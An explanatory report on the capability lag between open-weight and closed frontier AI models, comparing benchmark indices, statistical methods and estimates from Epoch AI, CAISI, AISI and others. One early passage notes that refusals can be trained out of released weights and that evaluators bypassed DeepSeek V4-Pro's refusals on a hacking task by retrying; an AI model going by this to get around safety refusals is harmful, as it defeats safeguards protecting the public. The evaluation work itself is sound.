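# The capability lag between open-weight and closed frontier AI models

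## What does it mean for open-weight models to be months behind?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the finished model responds to an input. A closed model stays on its developer's servers or those of licensed partners, and users reach it through a chat window or a programming interface. Since 2023, the most capable publicly known models have almost always been closed. Evaluators usually express how far behind open-weight models are as a length of time, and recent estimates range from about three months to about ten.

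A reported lag of, say, six months depends on decisions about which models count as open, how to score them, what counts as catching up, and whether to look back or forward from the present. Different decisions can produce different figures from the same models.

### Open weights, closed models, open source

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, defines closed-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* as those with private parameters, accessible only through interfaces that the developer controls, and open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for scientists who want to study a model's inner workings. It counts a model as open-weight only if the developer supplies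 the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. For measuring the lag, the two definitions cover much the same models, because weights would be of little use without a tokenizer or an architecture.

Open weights do not make a model open source. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, developers often call a release "open" when they have shared only the weights and withheld other critical components, such as the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024 that also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Someone with only the weights can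 run and alter the model but cannot retrace how the developer made it.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes much of the data on this subject, sorts into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is restricted-use, and Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, is non-commercial. This report counts both as open-weight because a licence does not physically stop anyone from copying a file.

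"Open-weight" and "closed" describe individual models, not companies or countries. In August 2025 OpenAI released both GPT-5, which is closed, and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models and sells others only as a service. Because most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, the gap between open and closed models is easy to confuse with the gap between Chinese and American models. Some evaluators measure the gap between countries when readers want the gap between open and closed models.

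Releasing weights matters mainly because a developer cannot take them back. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, fix a safeguard that someone has broken, or withdraw the model. AISI notes that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because people can copy the files and run them on unmonitored private machines. In 2023, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta at first fought to take down model weights that had begun to spread, and a few months later it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

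A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that safeguard after release, but someone with the weights can often train the refusals out without much trouble. AISI's testers did not need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026. It occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

AISI also lists benefits of the same openness. An organisation can host the model privately without sending data to its maker, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Some safety research is impossible without access to weights. AISI is interested in the lag because openness brings both benefits and risks. The lag gives defenders against cyberattacks time to prepare with the best closed systems before similar capabilities may become available without the safeguards.

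### Score gap and lag

On a graph of capability against date, one line shows the highest score any closed model has reached so far, and a lower line shows the same for open-weight models. Each line rises a step when a new model sets a record. The score gap is the vertical distance between the lines on a given date, measured in points on the graph's capability scale. The lag is the horizontal distance between them at a given score, which is the number of months from when a closed model first reached that score to when an open-weight model did.

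Both the time lag and the score gap are useful, and they can give quite different impressions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compares models on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore both 3.4 months and nine points behind, but the time lag alone doesn't show how much closed models had improved in the meantime.

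What connects the two is the pace of the closed frontier. If the upper line is roughly straight, then

lag ≈ score gap ÷ points gained per month by the closed frontier.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models from several years on one scale and fitted a line with a single bend to the top scores over time. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. The closed frontier therefore needed about ten months to rise 0.3 units at the earlier pace and about five at the later one. If open-weight models stayed 0.3 units behind throughout, their lag in months would halve even though the score gap had not narrowed.

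The lag may therefore change because the closed frontier has changed speed, so a change in the lag is not by itself evidence that open models are catching up or falling further behind. The acceleration in April 2024 is somewhat uncertain. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. But they also cite separate work that found a similar acceleration in 2024 in the length of tasks that models can complete.

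### Timing a threshold

The most direct way to measure the lag is to look at one benchmark at a time. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score. For each of a series of scores, such as every five percentage points, the lag is the time between the day a closed model first reaches that score and the day an open-weight model first does.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and o1-preview passed thresholds on various benchmarks that no earlier model had reached. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that passed several of the same thresholds. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, so the lag on each of those shared thresholds is measured as 4.3 months.

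The result did not hold on every test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, did not fully catch up on *WeirdML*, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning coding tasks. Some lags on that benchmark continued past January 2025. An open model can match a closed model on one test and still trail it on another, which is a good reason to use many tests.

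The method also assumes that evaluators tested every serious contender. If they missed the first open-weight model to reach a threshold, the measured lag runs until a later model reaches it and comes out too long. If they missed the first closed model, the measured lag starts late and comes out too short. Luck also matters, because the first model to reach a threshold is more likely than most to have scored a little above its true ability. Evaluators who test more closed models than open ones give the closed side more chances at a lucky early crossing. Finally, one strong closed release may pass four thresholds at once, and a later open release may pass the same four. All four lags then measure the same interval, so an analyst who counted them as independent data points would be overconfident.

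All the lags here are measured between models' release dates, not the dates on which developers finished training them. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The lag between public models can therefore understate how far open-weight models are behind the best models that closed laboratories have in-house.

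### Many benchmarks, one number

Threshold crossing produces a separate lag for each test. It also works only briefly on most benchmarks, because they go from too hard to too easy within a few years and can no longer distinguish strong models from one another. The alternative is to combine many benchmarks into one index and measure the lag on that.

The tool for this comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who did not all sit the same paper. Item response theory estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government evaluator at the standards agency NIST, uses the simplest version. CAISI (2026) treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions, and assumes that

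P(success) = σ(θ − δ).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher, and a 27% chance when it is one unit lower. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because it describes each task with a single number. The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best account for a grid of successes and failures. Tasks that only strong models solve get a high δ, and the models that solve them get a high θ.

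The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e raised to the power θ − δ, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets its scale so that every 200 points of ability triples the odds. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. For a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores predict a success rate of about 75% for Opus 4.6 and about 93% for GPT-5.5.

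CAISI's estimate of the lag depends partly on judgement. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Its published table for V4 Pro has nine benchmarks, including one for abstract reasoning and three for mathematics, so under those weights the reasoning test would count as much as the three mathematics tests combined. CAISI then draws trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models over time and measures the lag between them. That gap is similar, but not identical, to the gap between closed and open models.

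The other index that matters most here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model. Ho and colleagues set out its method in their paper, and the central equation is a close relative of CAISI's:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The extra term, α_b, is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The slope is steeper for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard tasks, because a small improvement takes a model from failing most of the equally hard tasks to passing most of them.

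Another difference is that CAISI fits its statistical model to results on individual tasks, whereas Ho and colleagues use each AI model's average score on a whole benchmark. For MMLU, a general-knowledge test, a single percentage summarizes about 16,000 questions. They used averages because they wanted to include a wide range of benchmarks, many of which have no public question-by-question results. This makes each benchmark's weight somewhat arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any questions.

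No single benchmark spans the history of language models, so Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale, a procedure they call stitching. The earliest GPT models would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and o1 and its successor o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. But some models have taken both an easy test and a middling one, so their scores can be used to compare the difficulty of the two tests. Other models link the middling test to a hard one in the same way, and with enough of these overlaps, all the tests can be placed on the same scale. The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and the equation fills in the rest. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

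Such a fit determines only differences, because adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI sets the zero point and the unit size by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score is relative to these two, so a score of 150 means nothing in isolation. Epoch AI intends ten points to represent the same step anywhere on the scale. It reports that when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI now also fits it with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model except the two anchors, whose scores are fixed.

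Epoch fits all the models together, so new data can change old scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the table published with Epoch's October 2025 lag estimate and 147 in the May 2026 table. That three-point change is large relative to the whole score gap of around eight points, so an analyst should take both curves from the same edition.

A single number per model can capture most of the variation in benchmark results. Ho and colleagues' equation accounts for about 81% of it on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, which suggests that developers aim at different strengths. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic worry in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Statisticians built the standard tools for exams with many test-takers, but AI benchmarks test few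 models on far more questions, and the models' abilities may cluster instead of spreading out smoothly.

Measuring a lag with an index also requires a definition of catching up. Because scores carry error, Epoch doesn't require an open-weight model to score higher than the closed model it is compared with. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2, at 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, at 126, a lag of about 14 months, because a one-point difference was within the noise. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the refits.

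The 5% rule favors open models. The May 2026 analysis gives an average lag of four months under that rule and six months if the open model's score must be strictly higher. The score gap offers a rough check. One unit on the scale of Ho and colleagues is worth about 24 ECI points, judging by the two anchor models' positions on each scale, so their later pace of 0.689 units a year is about 16 ECI points a year. At that pace, the eight-point gap that Epoch measured takes just under six months to cover, so the stricter rule agrees better with the picture of two curves.

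### Looking back and looking forward

The lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the closed frontier was at the level of today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier.

Once an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags are the same length and differ only in the date they are assigned to. For example, the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 are the backward-looking lag for January 2025 and the forward-looking lag for September 2024. For the present, only the backward-looking lag can be calculated. *How far behind is open-source AI?* computes its figure as D − T, where D is the release date of the open-weight model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal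 or higher score. Both dates are in the past, whereas a forward-looking lag for today would require the release date of a model that does not exist yet.

If scores rise linearly, the backward-looking lag is the score gap divided by the past pace of the closed frontier, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the future pace of the open one. Suppose the gap is eight points and the closed frontier has been gaining 16 points a year. The backward-looking lag is then six months. If open-weight models go on to gain only 12 points a year, they will need eight months to reach the level that closed models hold today, and if they gain 20, they will need less than five. The forward-looking lag can't be measured from today's benchmark results because it depends on how fast open-weight models improve from now on.

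Averaging the lags only for thresholds that closed models passed over the past year and open-weight models have since matched gives too low a figure. It leaves out the thresholds that no open-weight model has matched, and those are the slow ones. Say closed models pass five thresholds on 1 January. By 1 July, open-weight models have matched two of them, one after three months and one after five, so the average lag for those two is four months. The lag on each of the other three is already six months. Even if open-weight models matched all three that same day, the average over the five would be 5.2 months, and it will be higher if they take longer.

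Statisticians call such observations censored, and leaving them out biases the forward-looking estimate downwards. The bias is worst for the most recent thresholds, because any lag that has already ended for those must be short. A chart that plotted each completed lag by the date of its closed model would therefore tend to slope downwards towards the present, even if the underlying lag had stayed the same.

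Dating each lag by its open-weight model avoids this, because the lag is already complete when an open model crosses a threshold. Today's estimate is then comparable with one from a year ago. But this method leaves out capabilities that no open model has reached yet. AISI found in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months before it, including Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI cautioned that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. They had not done so when AISI published, so their lag behind those two models could not yet be measured.

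## How has the lag changed since 2023?

Since 2023, the lag has varied from one release to the next, and some of the available measures show it shrinking while others do not. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. Epoch AI gave an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The October 2025 figure is an average going back to January 2023, which includes almost all of the time when the lag was supposedly a year, so much of the apparent fall comes from a change of measure.

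### Catching up with GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes Meta's Llama-2-70B, released that July, as the first open model to approach the frontier, but it did not get very close. Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists ECI scores of 113 for Llama-2-70B and 126 for GPT-4. That 13-point gap is wider than the average gap in either of Epoch AI's later estimates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI recorded 25% for Llama-2-70B, the score expected from guessing, and 33% for GPT-4.

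Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's November 2024 report. Epoch AI analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018, looking at training compute and at how the top models performed on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Ben Cottier, the lead researcher, told TIME that the best open model was on par with closed ones, "but with a lag of about one year".

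The 16-month lag is correct, but it is measured from GPT-4, and closed models improved little in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the October 2025 edition of the ECI, GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-4o scored 128.4, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4 but only 71 days after GPT-4o, the closed model nearest to it in score, so raising the reference score by about two points cuts the lag by more than a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and also finds a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B.

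Epoch AI estimates that the gap then closed completely for a while. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of that summer, scored 130, and Epoch treated the two-point difference from Llama 3.1 405B as a tie. The GPQA Diamond results are consistent with that, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%, each with a standard error of about three points. In August 2024, good data therefore supported both the claim that open models had needed 16 months to catch up and the claim that they were level with the frontier.

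### Reasoning models and DeepSeek R1

The tie ended after seven weeks, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. o1-mini scored almost nine ECI points above Llama 3.1 405B. At the end of December, the leading open-weight model on the index was DeepSeek-V3, at 132.3, compared with 140.6 for the full version of o1. Epoch AI also compared o1 on individual tests with Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best open-weight model on those tests. o1 led by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition math problems.

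DeepSeek's R1 closed most of that gap in January 2025. In an edition of the index that includes models up to December 2025, Epoch AI scored R1 at 139.3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, at 141.0. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, also finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release.

The main contrary evidence comes from WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks on which R1 fell short of o1 and the narrow gap of early 2025 never appeared. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and other Chinese developers released Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 that spring and summer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the updated R1 still did not reach o1 on these tasks, and the other three models roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had matched OpenAI's first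 reasoning models on the benchmark.

The leading open developer also changed. In late 2024, TIME suggested that the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 openly, as most people expected. Meta did so in April 2025, but the stronger of the two Llama 4 models in the October 2025 edition scored only 133.5 on the ECI. That was seven points below o1 and also below a DeepSeek-V3 update released two weeks before Llama 4, which scored 136.2. The open-weight models that set records on the ECI after that were Chinese.

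### Epoch AI's estimates of October 2025 and May 2026

Epoch AI's October 2025 figure of three months is 3.5 rounded down, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch measured how much later open models reached each score than closed models did, then averaged across scores. The average score gap was 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, with an interval of 0 to 14. Wide intervals are to be expected for a period that included both a tie and a nine-point jump.

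In October 2025, Epoch warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because several recent open models did not yet have enough benchmark results to receive a score. The highest-scoring open model in that month's edition was the May 2025 update of R1, about ten points below GPT-5. Alibaba had released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B in July, but it had no score yet. It scores 145.8 in the May 2026 edition, about four points below GPT-5. Missing data therefore accounted for more than half of the gap in the October index. Epoch also guessed, wrongly, that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b would improve on R1. It scores 140.8 in the later edition, against 142.2 for the updated R1.

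The May 2026 table can be used to track the lag over a year on one edition of the index. For each of five leading open-weight releases, the calculation below gives the time since a closed model first scored higher. It does not account for statistical noise.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model to score higher | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | 28 May 2025 | 142.19 | o1, December 2024 (142.83) | 5.3 months |
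| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.81 | o3, April 2025 (147.27) | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.46 | o3, April 2025 (147.27) | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.22 | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.00) | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (153.45) | 5.0 months |

I would not read much into the ups and downs here.

 

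These lag estimates are sensitive to small differences in score. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored one point higher, it would have beaten both o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Its lag would then have been measured from the release of GPT-5 and come to 3.8 months, about half as long.

In the last row, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was five months behind at release, but Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. One reason for the difference is that Epoch allows for noise by counting an open model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Epoch's ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) mostly overlap, so Kimi K2.6 may well count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, and perhaps also with GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7 in December. If the first clearly better models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from 5 February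 2026, the lag at release would be only 2.4 months.

The other reason, which works in the opposite direction, is that Epoch measured the lag every day from 1 January to 28 May, not only on release days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Without the allowance for noise, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on 20 April and 6.3 months behind on 28 May. This daily growth is why Epoch's average under the strict rule is six months, longer than Kimi K2.6's five months at release. Under the lenient rule, the average is four months.

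The score gap is easier to check than the time lag because it doesn't require a rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Over the 148 days, the best closed score in the table averaged 8.2 points above the best open score, which agrees with the 8 that Epoch reports. The gap was about six points just after Kimi K2.5 came out in late January and nine and a half by mid-April, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro.

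Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as "widening slightly" since October, but the evidence for that is weak. The October and May estimates are not directly comparable, because the first gives equal weight to each score level over almost three years and the second gives equal weight to each day over five months. Even if they were comparable, the May estimate of four months lies well inside the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The score gaps, 7 points in October (interval 0 to 14) and 8 points in May (interval 7 to 11), are also compatible with no change.

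### A forecast of zero

Other analysts have measured the lag on indices from the testing company Artificial Analysis, where open models seem to be catching up more steadily. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open-weight models up to 17 June 2026 and kept the 23 that beat every earlier open model. On the Intelligence Index, the lag was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 came out 9.8 months after the closed model it matched, Claude 3 Opus. The lag was narrowest in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro came out 2.2 months after Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it was 3.4 months in June.

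The high starting point of that decline is doubtful. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scored more than five points above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to beat it were o1-preview and o1-mini, released 3.5 months before it. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore 3.5 months behind on the ECI but almost ten months behind on the tracker's index. The tracker scores all models on the current version of the Intelligence Index, whose tests are hard enough for the models of 2026. Older models all score low on it, and the order of the 2023 models is noisy, according to the tracker's notes. Solar Mini, an early model, had to be removed from the series by hand because the index ranked it above open models of its time that were clearly stronger. DeepSeek-V3 is a later model, but its odd position relative to Claude 3 Opus suggests that some of the same problem persists into 2024.

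*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fits a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since about the summer of 2024, and the line reaches zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the prediction partly as a joke and then presented evidence against it. Across all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement came from coding, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two on the coding index. On most of the other measures, the lag grew moderately.

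The flat average is also flawed because it counts some abilities more than once. Its 18 measures include both broad indices and individual tests, as well as two versions of AIME, a mathematics competition. But the exercise shows that the choice of tests can produce or remove the trend.

On 3 December 2026, the day of the predicted tie, Raschka published his own measurements. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The lag was therefore about three months, close to the other tracker's June figure of 3.4 months.

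Raschka used the company's Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time, rather than the Intelligence Index that Dborin had extrapolated, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. The two indexes could in principle rank the leading models differently. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's 31-point gap to the frontier on the Progress Index is hard to reconcile with a tie, since it is more than twice the model's 14-point lead over Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

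A straight line is a poor guide to how the lag changes. The lag is zero only when an open-weight model equals the best closed model available that day, and every new closed release resets the target. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Over the next 29 days, the lag grew to 93 days because no better open model came out.

Raschka's figures for earlier releases also show little sign that the lag is heading to zero. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. The first and last of these models were released more than two years apart, but their lags differ by a week. The figures cover a few prominent models and are not a full record.

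### The lag between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI has also compared the best American and Chinese models since 2023. On the ECI, the Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch notes that this gap closely resembles the one between open and closed models. Treating the two gaps as interchangeable does little harm for most of 2026 but can mislead over the longer period.

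Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest example of how the gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the US. It brought open-weight models level with closed ones in the summer of 2024, but it is American, so it did not improve China's position. The best Chinese models in that edition of the index, DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, both scored about 125, almost three points lower. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, by contrast, is Chinese and closed, so it counts towards China's position but not that of open-weight models.

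Epoch also used a stricter rule for catching up here, treating two models as equal only if they were within one ECI point of each other. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 405B would not have tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored two points higher. Epoch also averaged the lag over days, as it later did in May 2026, so one long wait for a model to catch up has a large effect on the average. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release, and none had passed o3 by the end of 2025, more than eight months after its release. The lag estimates of seven months here and three months in October 2025 therefore differ because of the method as well as the choice of models.

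By December 2026, American open-weight models were about three months behind Chinese ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and only matched Claude Fable 5, released 177 days before Raschka's measurement. A policy that affected only Chinese developers would therefore change the open frontier by a very different amount than one that affected only American developers.

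### Has the lag shrunk?

The estimates cover different periods and measure different things, which matters more than the order in which they appeared.

| Date of estimate | Period covered | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Models since 2018 | Individual benchmarks | About a year; 16 months for GPT-4 | Epoch AI, via TIME |
| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, averaged over scores | 3.5 months; 7 points | Epoch AI |
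| Around January 2026 | 2023 to December 2025 | ECI, China behind the US | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | January to May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | 4 months (6 under the strict rule); 8 points | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | 2023 to June 2026 | Intelligence Index, at release | 3.4 months (9.8 at the widest, 2.2 at the narrowest) | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| June 2026 | Up to June 2026 | Average of 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Just under 5 months, flat | Dborin |
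| December 2026 | May 2024 to December 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |

The lag at GPT-4's level was more than a year, and no later lag on a general index has been as long. The evidence that the lag has kept shrinking since the summer of 2024 comes mainly from the Intelligence Index, whose early values are the least reliable. Epoch AI has described the gap as widening slightly in its newsletter, but in the introduction to *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, it describes open models as getting closer to the best proprietary ones.

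Epoch's estimates from autumn 2026 each cover a single field, so they do not settle how the overall lag has changed. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Earlier in the year, AISI had measured a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for older open-weight models.

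Most of the evidence since mid-2024 fits a lag of roughly three to six months with no clear trend. Open-weight developers have still progressed quickly, since the closed frontier has probably been moving faster since April 2024 than before.

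## Why do evaluators find anything from three to ten months?

Estimates of the lag can differ widely even for a single model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight model from April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models that were then roughly two months old. CAISI ran its own tests, found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the closed frontier.

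DeepSeek's own report, in a passage that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted, put V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests, slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. Writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk said in *DeepSeek V4* that the model felt further behind than that. The lag was only 2.2 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists V4 Pro at 52 on that index and the leader, GPT-5.5, at 60.

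### CAISI's tests and what they found

CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. The nine tests cover five domains. Two are held out, meaning their questions are not public, so developers should not have been able to train on them. One of these is PortBench, built by CAISI, in which a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation calls semi-private because a few outside parties may have seen them.

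| Benchmark | Domain | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
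| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, and was within a point of it on GPQA Diamond. Those five results are consistent with the two-month figure. But V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond (a set of hacking puzzles), PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

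Those three tests also carry about half of the weight. CAISI weights domains equally, so the only cyber test and the only abstract reasoning test in the table each get a fifth, and PortBench gets a tenth. These weights are approximate because CAISI's statistical fit also draws on older benchmarks.

Overall, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro on CAISI's scale (1,260 against 800). The tripling of the odds for every 200 points is rounded from a factor of ten for every 400, so that lead works out as

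10^(460/400) ≈ 14,

or about 14 times the odds. That factor applies to single tasks, and the scores on whole benchmarks give smaller ratios. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds were about 4.5 times V4 Pro's. A benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, and these make the averages look more alike.

CAISI found a shorter lag for the next leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) placed the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. On Artificial Analysis's index, the same release lags by only 3.4 months.

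The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that open models were catching up. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests they shared. On the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%. CAISI's July table also has no abstract reasoning test, so GLM-5.2 was not tested on the puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly. Two models with nearly the same scores can therefore be matched to closed models released four months apart.

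CAISI had seen a similar pattern in 2025 but had not yet expressed the results in months. In September, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest (93.1% against 91.8%) but clearly lower on SWE-Bench Verified (56.2% against 63.0%), which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

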